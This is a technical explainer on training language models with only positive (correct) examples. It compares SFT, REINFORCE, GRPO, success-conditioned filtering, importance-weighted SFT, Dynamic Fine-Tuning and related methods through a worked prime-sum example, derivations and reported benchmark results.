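# Training language models on positive examples only

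## What it means to train on good answers only

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then adapt it to follow instructions and solve problems, a stage called post-training. Most post-training methods use example answers. A positive example is an answer known to be correct or acceptable for its prompt, and a negative example is one known to be wrong or unacceptable. Some methods use only positive examples, making good answers more probable without explicitly lowering the probability of bad ones.

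Developers train on good answers only for two reasons. Sometimes they have no negative examples; a book of worked solutions, for example, contains no wrong ones. In other cases they have negatives, often in large numbers because the model itself produced them, and leave them out on purpose. The training code can be identical in both cases, but a developer without negatives has to decide whether they are worth the effort of collecting, while a developer who has them has to decide whether training on them would help or do harm.

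### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens, each conditioned on what came before:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\;\cdots\;\pi(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula and calls $\pi$ a policy, the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In the usual setting, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the complete answer counts as a single action and receives one score, however long it is. Researchers call this kind of one-step problem a bandit.

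Suppose a policy is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a question Lambert uses, and has only four possible answers. Answer A adds the primes in order and answer B adds them in pairs; both get the correct sum, 77. Answer C includes 1 as a prime and gets 78. Answer D omits 2 and gets 75. The policy gives A a probability of 0.15, B 0.10, C 0.60 and D 0.15. Its pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct, is therefore 0.25, and its most likely answer, C, is wrong.

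Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change such a policy. The developer supplies an answer and adjusts the model to reduce the log-loss

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th one. For answer A, the loss starts at 1.90 and would fall to 0.51 if A's probability rose to 0.6. The formula doesn't refer to C, but C's probability still falls because the four probabilities must sum to one, so any increase in A's probability has to come from the other answers.

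SFT needs someone to supply the good answers. With a verifier, a program or judge that marks an answer as a success or a failure, the model can generate its own. For the prime question, a short script can extract the final number and compare it with 77. For a programming task, Lambert's example is a set of unit tests, with a reward of 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. "Correct" then means "accepted by the verifier", which is not always the same as being right. An answer that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel would pass. Conversely, *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives zero to any answer that runs into a limit of 4,352 tokens, so some of its failures are unfinished rather than mistaken.

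Suppose now that a developer samples many answers, keeps those that pass, and fits the policy to them. Bayes' rule gives the target. With $r=1$ for a correct answer and $r=0$ for a wrong one, the policy's behaviour given success is

$$\pi^{+}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)}{\text{pass rate}}$$

This puts A at 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 and B at 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. Replacing a policy with its own behaviour given success is called success conditioning. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) gives this formula and the corresponding one for failures, which puts C at 0.8 and D at 0.2. It also shows that $\pi^{+}$ is the policy that minimises the log-loss on the successful samples.

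A perfect fit would thus raise the pass rate from 0.25 to 1 with no wrong answers in the training data. Any reason to use failures must come from how real training falls short of a perfect fit. A real prompt has far more than four possible answers, the samples cover few of them, training stops after a finite number of steps, and the same parameters are used for all prompts.

### Policy gradients, with and without failures

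Reinforcement learning starts from the score. For one prompt with 0/1 rewards, the expected reward $J$ is the pass rate, and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters follows in two steps. Write $J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)$, then use the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

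The expectation is over answers from the current policy, so a handful of samples can estimate it. This expectation is the policy gradient, and the algorithm that follows the estimate is REINFORCE (Williams, 1992). A wrong answer has $r=0$ and drops out of the sum, so REINFORCE in its plainest form trains only on successes. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that give zero weight to the push against failures.

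The estimate is noisy, so it is standard to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. The difference $r-b$ is called the advantage. With the pass rate as the baseline, each correct sample in the example has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25, so wrong samples now contribute to the update with a negative sign. The baseline does not change the expected gradient, because $\mathbb{E}[\,b\, \nabla \log \pi\,] = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)$, which is zero since the probabilities sum to one.

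We can check this on the four answers by treating the model as if it had one free logit (the raw score before normalisation into probabilities) for each. The average push on the logits is +0.1125 for A, +0.075 for B, −0.15 for C and −0.0375 for D, with or without the baseline. On average, then, successes alone carry the information needed to suppress C. But this equality holds for an average over unlimited samples from the current policy. It fails with small samples and with off-policy training, which uses samples from an older model or another source. Le Roux and colleagues show that in off-policy training the baseline changes what the update optimises, and that the negative terms can become unstable.

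Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes its baseline from the samples themselves. It draws a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Eight samples from the example policy would typically contain one A, one B, five Cs and one D. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer therefore receives 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

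| Answer | Probability | Verdict | Share among successes | Share among failures | Typical count in 8 samples | GRPO advantage per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | correct | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.10 | correct | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 |
| C | 0.60 | wrong | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.15 | wrong | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.58 |

The practical difference is clearest for answers that are not sampled. Suppose A and B are both correct, but both successes in the group were A. Under plain REINFORCE, each A lowers the logit of every other answer in proportion to that answer's probability, so B's logit drops along with those of C and D. Under GRPO, the eight advantages sum to zero, so these side effects cancel and B's logit does not change. Decugis and colleagues derive this cancellation for single tokens.

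GRPO cannot learn from failure when all eight answers in a group are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. Such a group also contributes nothing to a method that keeps only successes. At a pass rate of 0.25, all eight answers are wrong in about one group in ten (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10).

*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT, GRPO and several methods in between with a single formula, in which each method multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by a coefficient. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "negative gradient" for cases where that coefficient is negative, so the update explicitly lowers the answer's probability. Tajwar and colleagues count REINFORCE among the methods that have a negative gradient, but they mean the common version with normalised rewards, in which below-average answers get a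 negative score. Their classification is therefore consistent with that of Decugis and colleagues, since whether REINFORCE uses failures depends on the version.

### Four situations that pass for a lack of negatives

The simplest case is a data set of demonstrations, each of which is one correct answer supplied from outside the model, with no information about other answers. Early instruction-following models started this way. According to Lambert, the classic recipe used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. If the only demonstration for the prime question is A, the log-loss is lowest when A has probability 1 and both B and C have probability 0. Nothing in the data indicates that one of B and C is right and the other wrong.

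In other fields, failures happened but nobody wrote them down. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, note that chemists run many unsuccessful experiments, which go largely unused. A review, *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this to chemists not publishing failed reactions, although models need them to avoid a bias towards predicting success. Publishing in psychology also favours success. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison there in which 96% of standard papers reported a positive result, against 44% of papers in a format where the journal guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Lee infers that language models trained on the literature overestimate the chance of success. This is plausible, but Lee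 only proposes an experiment to test it.

When failures aren't recorded, the main information lost is the base rate. A policy with a pass rate of 0.025 that produces A and B in the same 3:2 proportion would leave the same record of successes as the policy in the example, 60% A and 40% B, so nobody could tell from the record which policy produced it.

Some failures are too dangerous or expensive to produce. A robot can break itself or hurt someone, and an agent with access to real files can delete them. Even harmless attempts can be expensive. Russo points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) that generating and labelling attempts is often far more expensive than running extra training steps on existing data. These negatives fall between missing and unused, since the developer could in principle get them but has to decide whether they are worth the risk or expense.

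In the fourth situation, unlike in the other three, failures are plentiful, but it is unclear how useful their content is. There are usually many more ways to be wrong than to be right. Decugis and colleagues measured the internal representations of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers and found the correct ones much more concentrated than the failures, which add noise to the update. A developer might reasonably drop the failures for that reason, although Decugis and colleagues also found that some of this noise keeps the policy from narrowing too far.

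But some failures may be more useful for training than others. Hamdan and Yuret, in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), sorted wrong answers into incorrect, irrelevant and unrelated ones and trained a separate model with each kind. The plausible incorrect answers raised accuracy the most. Their system scores a given answer by comparing its likelihood under two models, one of them trained on wrong answers, so the result is about distinguishing between answers and may not apply to generating them. Still, it fits the running example. The policy gives C a probability of 0.60, which training needs to shift to A and B. The policy would learn almost nothing from a page of gibberish, because it would almost never produce one.

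### When successes are the scarce thing

All four situations assume that good answers are available. On hard problems they are often scarce, and discarding failures leaves even less data to train on. A policy needs on average four samples per success at a pass rate of 0.25, and a hundred at a pass rate of 0.01. At the lower rate, a method that keeps only successes discards an average of 99 samples for each one it keeps, which Le Roux and colleagues call "wasted inference". In the controlled data set of Toniato and colleagues, the chemistry model learned from as few as 20 successful reactions alongside at least 40 times as many failed ones. Training on the successes alone would have discarded more than 97% of the data.

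Filtering also removes more answers from some prompts than from others. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples answers from a model, keeps those a verifier accepts, and fine-tunes on them. Chaudhry applied it to 100 counting problems, 34 of them hard, drawing 192 answers to each from a base model. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers kept (about 7%) came from the hard problems, and five of the 100 problems yielded no correct answers. Unless the developer corrects for this, a data set built this way has the most examples of what the model could already do.

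### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Some claims about positive-only training are mathematical derivations. For example, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that averaging $\nabla \log \pi$ over the successful answers gives exactly the gradient of the logarithm of the pass rate. Such a result identifies the objective that an update optimizes, but not how much a real model will improve on it.

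A proof can guarantee an outcome, but only under its assumptions. Russo proved that success conditioning never lowers the expected reward if the new policy matches its target exactly. Sarangi and Sinha proved that adding a well-chosen contrast with failures does at least as well as success conditioning in one-step problems, but also constructed a multi-step problem where it does worse. Anyone applying such a theorem to a language model has to check whether a long answer behaves like one step, and whether the model matches its target closely enough for the guarantee to be useful.

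Experiments show how real models behave, but only in the settings tested. Chaudhry was unusually careful, registering the main hypotheses before training and tuning the success-only method more thoroughly than the method it was compared with. But the study covers one synthetic task family and one base model, with three training runs per condition. Re-evaluating the same trained model on a different machine changed its test score by up to 2.3 percentage points, so differences of two or three points between methods are weak evidence on their own.

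Reports from production systems have the advantage of scale but usually lack a comparison. According to Lambert, the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ran large-scale reinforcement learning, sampled and filtered about 800,000 answers for a round of supervised fine-tuning, and then returned to reinforcement learning. So the training of a very capable model can include a positive-only stage. It is hard to say how much that stage contributed, because the model also learned from failures in the stages before and after it.

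## Filtering and weighting: supervised methods that use only successes

Most supervised methods that learn from successes maximise the same expression:

$$\sum_{(x,y)} w(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x), \qquad w(x,y)\ge 0$$

The sum runs over pairs of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, and $w$ is the weight on each pair. This is weighted behaviour cloning, and ordinary SFT is the case where every weight is 1. A developer chooses where the answers come from and how to weight them. Much of reinforcement learning also fits this template, provided the data can change during training. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) presents reinforcement learning this way.

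If the answers come from a distribution $\mu$ and the policy fits the weighted data perfectly, it gives each answer a probability proportional to $\mu(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$. In the prime-sum example, the correct answers A and B have probabilities 0.15 and 0.10, and the wrong answers C and D have 0.60 and 0.15. Weighting correct answers by 1 and wrong ones by 0 produces the success-conditioned policy from the previous section, with A at 0.6 and B at 0.4.

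The condition $w \ge 0$ also bounds the objective from above, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. With a negative weight, an optimiser could improve the objective without limit by pushing a wrong answer's log-probability towards minus infinity. Le Roux and colleagues present removing negative examples as a simple way to avoid that failure.

### Rewards as weights

The standard justification for weighting answers by reward goes back to Dayan and Hinton, who in 1997 applied expectation-maximisation (EM) to reinforcement learning. EM is a general procedure for maximising a probability that is hard to maximise directly. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, give the derivation for language models. Let $S$ be the event that an answer succeeds. The goal is to maximise the log of the pass rate, and for any auxiliary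 distribution $q$ over answers,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[p(S\mid y,x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,p(S\mid y,x)}{q(y)}\right] + \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi(\cdot\mid x,S)\big)$$

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the first term on the right is a lower bound on the left side. EM alternates between two steps:

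1. The E-step holds the policy fixed and picks the $q$ that makes the KL term zero. This is the success-conditioned policy, $q(y) \propto \pi(y\mid x)\,p(S\mid y,x)$.
2. The M-step holds $q$ fixed and changes the policy to raise the lower bound. Only one part of the bound depends on the policy, $\mathbb{E}_q[\log \pi(y\mid x)]$, so this step is SFT on samples from $q$.

In the example, the log pass rate starts at log 0.25 ≈ −1.39, and the E-step sets the bound to this value. A perfect M-step then raises both to zero, so the pass rate becomes 1.

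Peters and Schaal's reward-weighted regression (2007), which they developed for robot control, uses the reward itself as the weight, $w = R$. This allows partial credit, but the rewards must not be negative, and the target depends heavily on where zero is set. In the example, adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which answers are best, but it changes the weights from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1, which lowers the target pass rate from 1 to 0.40.

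Exponential weights remove the restriction on sign. In advantage-weighted regression the weight is $\exp(A/\eta)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ is a temperature. Since the baseline multiplies every weight for a prompt by the same factor, it has no effect on the target for that prompt. The temperature sets how selective the weighting is:

| Weight | A | B | C | D | Target pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
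| Reward (1 or 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward plus 1 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Exponential, η = 1 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Exponential, η = 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

As the temperature approaches zero, exponential weighting becomes filtering. At any higher temperature, C and D stay in the training data with small positive weights, and C becomes less likely only because its share of the total weight falls. So these methods use failures, although they never apply a negative gradient. They are of little use to a developer who has no failures, because A and B have equal rewards and weighting them exponentially is the same as filtering.

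The finer grading may not help. Abdolmaleki and colleagues mention a finding that 0/1 weights often work better in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log of past behaviour. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives benchmark scores for three simulated robots on mixed-quality data. Cloning the best 10% of the recorded runs scored 40.6, 75.9 and 62.5, while AWAC, which uses exponential advantage weights, scored 40.5, 37.2 and 27.0. But IQL, which also trains its policy with exponential advantage weights and estimates the advantages differently, scored 44.2, 94.7 and 73.9. The advantage estimates probably matter more than the shape of the weighting.

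### The sample, filter and train loop

For language models with a verifier, most developers use 0/1 weights, and the model supplies the answers. The procedure is:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Run the verifier on every answer and discard the ones it rejects.
3. Optionally, remove duplicates or cap the number of answers per prompt, so that easy prompts don't dominate.
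4. Fine-tune on the remaining answers with the ordinary log-loss.
5. Stop, or return to step 1 with the new model.

The named variants differ in how many rounds they run and how they generate and select samples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually makes a single pass. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains on the model's own explanations when they end in the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint and samples a new explanation. ReST-EM runs several rounds, and in each one it generates data with the latest model but fine-tunes the original base model. In its original form, RAFT ranks the samples with a reward model and keeps the best, so it can be used where no program can check an answer.

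In a typical single pass, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025, *On the Generalization of SFT*) sampled four answers to each of 100,000 maths questions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept the correct ones, about 140,000. The other 260,000 or so were negatives that they had already generated and labelled, but the method leaves them out by design.

An example from Qin and Springenberg shows why one pass of filtering and fitting may not be enough. An agent can pull a left lever, which succeeds half the time, or a right lever, which always succeeds. A reference policy pulls each equally often. The successes then contain twice as many right pulls as left ones, so a policy fitted to them pulls right two thirds of the time. Its average reward is 5/6, which is better than the reference policy's 3/4 but below the 1 it would get by always pulling right. Left pulls remain in the data because the filter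 removes only the half that fail.

More rounds fix this. Each round of sampling and filtering multiplies an action's probability by its success rate, so the odds in favour of the right lever go from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, and the average reward reaches 0.90 after the second round and 0.94 after the third. One perfect round is enough for the prime question, because a complete answer is either right or wrong. But the opening line of a solution is like a lever in that it may lead to a correct answer half the time, and a single round of filtering will keep too many such openings. Le Roux and colleagues argue more generally that training without negative examples keeps the policy near the distribution that produced the data, which limits how far it can improve before new sampling.

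### Filtered fine-tuning as a lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg make the connection between filtering and reinforcement learning exact, drawing on older work about reward-weighted regression. The expected reward $J$ is an average over answers from the current policy $\pi$, while the data come from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Importance sampling corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each sample by a ratio of probabilities:

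$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u(y)\,R(y)\big], \qquad u(y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This requires that the reference policy could have produced any answer the new policy might give. For every positive $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u=1$. As long as the rewards are not negative, substituting the right side for $u$ gives

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(1+\log u)\,R\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R\,\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

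The constant contains only $R$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which training doesn't change. With 0/1 rewards, the remaining expectation is the reference policy's pass rate times the average log-probability of the successful answers. SFT on filtered data maximises this expectation, and therefore maximises a lower bound on expected reward.

Qin and Springenberg drop the constant when they state the result for SFT. Without it, the inequality holds trivially for text, because the pass rate is never negative and an average log-probability is never positive. With the constant, the bound equals the true reward at $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and has the same gradient there. The first small step of filtered SFT on a model's own samples is therefore a policy-gradient step.

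In the prime-sum example, the pass rate and its bound both start at 0.25 and then separate. When the policy reaches 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, $u$ is 4 for both answers. The true pass rate is then 1, but the bound is 0.25 × (1 + log 4) ≈ 0.60. With A at 0.99 and B at 0.01, the pass rate is still 1, but the bound drops to about 0.30. If B disappears, the bound is minus infinity. A loose bound can therefore rank policies quite differently from the reward. The difference helps here because it keeps B, a second correct solution, from disappearing. A later section covers the optimisation problem that filtering solves in its own right.

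### Importance-weighted SFT

The looseness comes from replacing $u$ with $1+\log u$ far from $u=1$. Qin and Springenberg's repair, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), moves the point where the two agree. They introduce an auxiliary distribution $q$ and apply the inequality to $\pi/q$, which leads to the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

on each successful answer. The bound is now exact when $\pi = q$. In practice $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model being trained, so the point of agreement follows the policy. The price is variance. An answer has thousands of tokens, its ratio is a product of thousands of factors, and a few examples can end up with nearly all the weight. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip each token's contribution and shrink the total before using it.

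In the lever example, iw-SFT finds the best policy from a single data set. Each update has the same effect as filtering fresh samples from the current policy, so the right lever's share keeps growing. Qin and Springenberg describe this as recovering information from the discarded failures. That is true in this case, but the information comes from the denominator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If a data set has twice as many right pulls as left, the right lever may succeed more often, or the reference policy may just have tried it more often. Knowing that the reference policy tried both equally rules out the second explanation. So iw-SFT adds information when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is known, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ shows how often each action was tried.

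In the prime-sum example there is nothing of this kind to recover, since A and B are both always correct. Plain SFT on data that is 60% A and 40% B pulls the policy back to that split whenever it drifts. If the policy drifts to 0.7 and 0.3 under iw-SFT, the weights become 0.7/0.15 ≈ 4.67 for A and 0.3/0.10 = 3 for B. The weighted data are then 70% A and 30% B, so the policy stays where it is. Every split between A and B is equally stable. This is consistent with the reward, which is 1 for every split, but if the policy accidentally loses B, the loss is permanent.

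The language-model experiment is further from the theory. Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces from another model. They couldn't compute that model's probabilities, so they used their own starting model as a stand-in for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ratio then measures how much more likely a trace has become since training began, and it contains no information about failed attempts. The method here only shifts weight towards the traces whose probability has risen most.

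It still scored higher than plain SFT on the same traces, with 66.7% accuracy against 56.7% on the AIME 2024 competition and 64.1% against 60.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500 the two were almost equal (94.8% and 94.4%). AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is three problems.

Their robotics experiments better separate the effects of quality scores and importance weights. In a simulated kitchen task, plain SFT on a small set of good runs scored 45.6. Weighting the runs by graded quality scores raised this to 58.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 61.8. The standard deviations over three training runs were between 4 and 9 points, so the 3.6-point gain from importance weights could easily be noise. Most of the improvement came from the quality scores, which add information by distinguishing better successes from worse ones.

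### Dynamic Fine-Tuning and its anchor

Wu and colleagues start from a data set with one reference answer $y^*$ per prompt and no negatives. They rewrite the SFT gradient as an on-policy average:

$$\nabla \log\pi(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

Read as a policy gradient, SFT has a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference exactly, multiplied by a factor $1/\pi$ that is very large for unlikely answers. Their repair, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the factor by weighting each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token:

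$$w_t = \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The optimiser treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, and the change takes one line of code.

The gradient of $\pi$ shrinks as $\pi$ does, which qualifies Wu and colleagues' argument that the $1/\pi$ factor causes excessively large gradients. Under SFT, the push on the reference token's logit is $1-\pi$, which never exceeds 1. Under DFT, it is $\pi(1-\pi)$. This reduces the push from 0.5 to 0.25 for a token with probability 0.5, and from 0.99 to about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01. DFT is therefore close to a token filter, removing most of the training signal from tokens to which the model assigns very low probability.

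This can help when a surprising token is an error or an arbitrary choice of wording, and Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". But it can hurt when the token is what the model needed to learn. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

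DFT's reported gains on maths are large. Training on 100,000 worked solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over five benchmarks from 15.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with DFT. The corresponding averages were 21.3, 23.6 and 37.2 for the 7-billion-parameter version, and 1.0, 6.3 and 11.0 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. When Wu and colleagues applied DFT to the 140,000 self-generated successes mentioned earlier, the 1.5B Qwen model reached 35.4, compared with 24.0 for plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They also tested iw-SFT with one pass over the data. DFT scored higher on four of the five models, and iw-SFT scored higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 39.6 to 37.2.

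DFT adds no information about which answers are right. Beyond the demonstrations, it uses only the model's existing confidence. The effect on the prime-sum example is easy to see if each whole answer is treated as a single token. Weighting the gradient of log-probability by the probability gives the gradient of the probability itself, so DFT on the data of 60% A and 40% B maximises $0.6\,\pi(A) + 0.4\,\pi(B)$. The 60/40 split that SFT would learn scores 0.52 on this objective, while putting everything on A scores 0.60, the maximum. Trained to the end, DFT would therefore eliminate B, a correct answer, because it is less common in the data. Real training works token by token and stops well before that, but it still favours the more common solution wherever two good solutions diverge.

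Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, treat DFT as one choice of $q$ in the lower-bound framework. They state a theorem that DFT's bound is strictly tighter than SFT's whenever the policy's probabilities vary across the demonstrations. Taken literally, this can't hold at the start of training on a model's own samples, because SFT's bound is already exact there. Tightness also doesn't seem to explain DFT's gains. The theorem concerns weights on whole answers, but Wu and colleagues found gains only with token-level weights. When they weighted whole answers, the average was 15.8, about the same as the untrained model's 15.9.

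The other half of the analysis by Zhu and colleagues is more convincing. Under DFT, answers that are already likely get more weight, which makes them likelier still, and the policy drifts away from where it started. Anchored SFT adds a penalty for drifting:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi)\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

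Apart from a constant, this KL term is the log-loss on tokens weighted by the base model's probabilities. Anchored SFT therefore still fits the template with non-negative weights. However, it also trains the model toward the base model's predictions, which are not checked for correctness.

On medical questions, with 10,000 training examples, LLaMA-2-7B scored 31.4 before training, 33.4 after SFT, 29.2 after DFT and 42.0 after Anchored SFT. The KL penalty doesn't produce this result by itself, since SFT with the penalty scored 31.0. On maths, with 100,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.2 with SFT, 26.0 with DFT and 30.5 with Anchored SFT. With 30,000 examples, though, DFT scored slightly higher than Anchored SFT, 27.7 to 27.2.

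All these figures come from papers that introduced the method they favour. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, ran the same methods as baselines for a different proposal of their own. Averaging six of their maths benchmarks gives:

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 53.6 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
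| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 36.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 36.7 |

DFT still beats SFT on all three models, but by about one to three points. Anchored SFT is the best of the three methods on one model and worse than plain SFT on the other two. The gap seems to be smaller mainly because the SFT baseline is stronger. On their maths test, the small Qwen model reached 60.7 with SFT and 64.4 with DFT, while Wu and colleagues reported 43.8 and 64.9 on a similar test. The evaluation settings clearly differ, since the untrained model scored 46.5 on the first test and 31.7 on the second. Even so, DFT is unlikely to double the score of a well-tuned SFT run.

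A related fix limits how fast the policy can change. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under a recent copy of the model, and sets the weight to zero once the ratio passes a limit such as 1.28. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this scored slightly below SFT on the maths it was trained for (47.0 against 48.0) but did much less damage to the model's other abilities. Accuracy on a test of instruction following fell from 73.9 to 54.4 with SFT, but only to 73.0 with the limit. The limit adds no information about which answers are correct.

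### Weighting by the current pass rate

Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning (OSW-FT), from September 2026, does collect something new during training. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, also start from one expert demonstration per prompt. Before each update, they sample $K$ answers from the current model, check them with a verifier, and compute the share $\hat p$ that are correct. The demonstration then gets the weight

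$$w = 1 - \hat p$$

With $K=2$, the paper's recommended setting, the weight is 1, 0.5 or 0. Prompts the model already solves get weight 0, and prompts it fails get the full SFT update.

Suppose the demonstration for the prime question is A. The policy's pass rate is 0.25, so two samples are both wrong with probability 0.56, one right and one wrong with probability 0.38, and both right with probability 0.06. The average weight is 0.75, the same as the advantage of a correct answer in the previous section. Wen and colleagues derive the weight from that connection. In the derivation, they replace the model's own successes with the demonstration, and the terms that would make its failures less likely disappear. They acknowledge that this step is not an identity.

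The method uses failures only as a count. The model never trains on C, but the weight on A stays high while the model keeps producing C. The count adds one number per prompt, which can change only how strongly the model learns from the demonstration, not the demonstration's content. If the model learned to solve the problem every time by method B, the weight would fall to zero and the update would stop pushing it towards A, whereas plain SFT would continue replacing B with A.

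Wen and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models on 10,000 multiple-choice questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's pass@16 on AIME 2024 was 30.0% before training, 26.7% after SFT and 36.7% after OSW-FT. Its accuracy was also higher with OSW-FT than with SFT on MATH-500 (79.0% against 76.4%) and GPQA Diamond (32.3% against 27.3%). The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 24.2% on MATH-500 with either OSW-FT or SFT, far below the 36.2% it reached with GRPO.

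An ablation on the smallest model supports the idea that the count is informative. The model scored 20.7% on GPQA Diamond when trained with the real weights and 15.2% with random weights that had the same average. Using one sample per prompt also gave 15.2%, two gave 20.2%, and eight gave almost no further improvement. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a difference of five points is about ten questions. The method also needs a reliable verifier, which a developer who has only a set of good answers may lack.

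### Limits of non-negative weights

An analysis from September 2026 looks at what token weights can do at all. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, write the update to the logits at one position as

$$w_t\,(e_{y_t} - \pi_t)$$

where $e_{y_t}$ is a vector with 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 elsewhere, and $\pi_t$ is the vector of the model's probabilities. With $w_t \ge 0$, this raises the demonstrated token and lowers all the others, or does nothing. DFT and similar schemes can strengthen or weaken the lesson from a token, but they can't turn it around, even if the token is a mistake. Li and colleagues are careful to say that this covers one term of the loss at one position. Because all positions share the same parameters, an update from one example can still undo the effect of another.

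Their alternative, SCALE, first runs ordinary SFT and freezes the resulting change to the model's weights. It then learns a multiplier for each token and each part of the network. A multiplier of 1 keeps the change as is, a value between 0 and 1 weakens it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 strengthens it. SCALE trains the multipliers to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions, which concentrates probability on fewer tokens. On maths benchmarks, SCALE averaged 37.8 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 43.6 on the 7-billion-parameter version, 5.0 and 6.1 points above DFT. On Qwen3-4B-Base the lead was 1.9 points.

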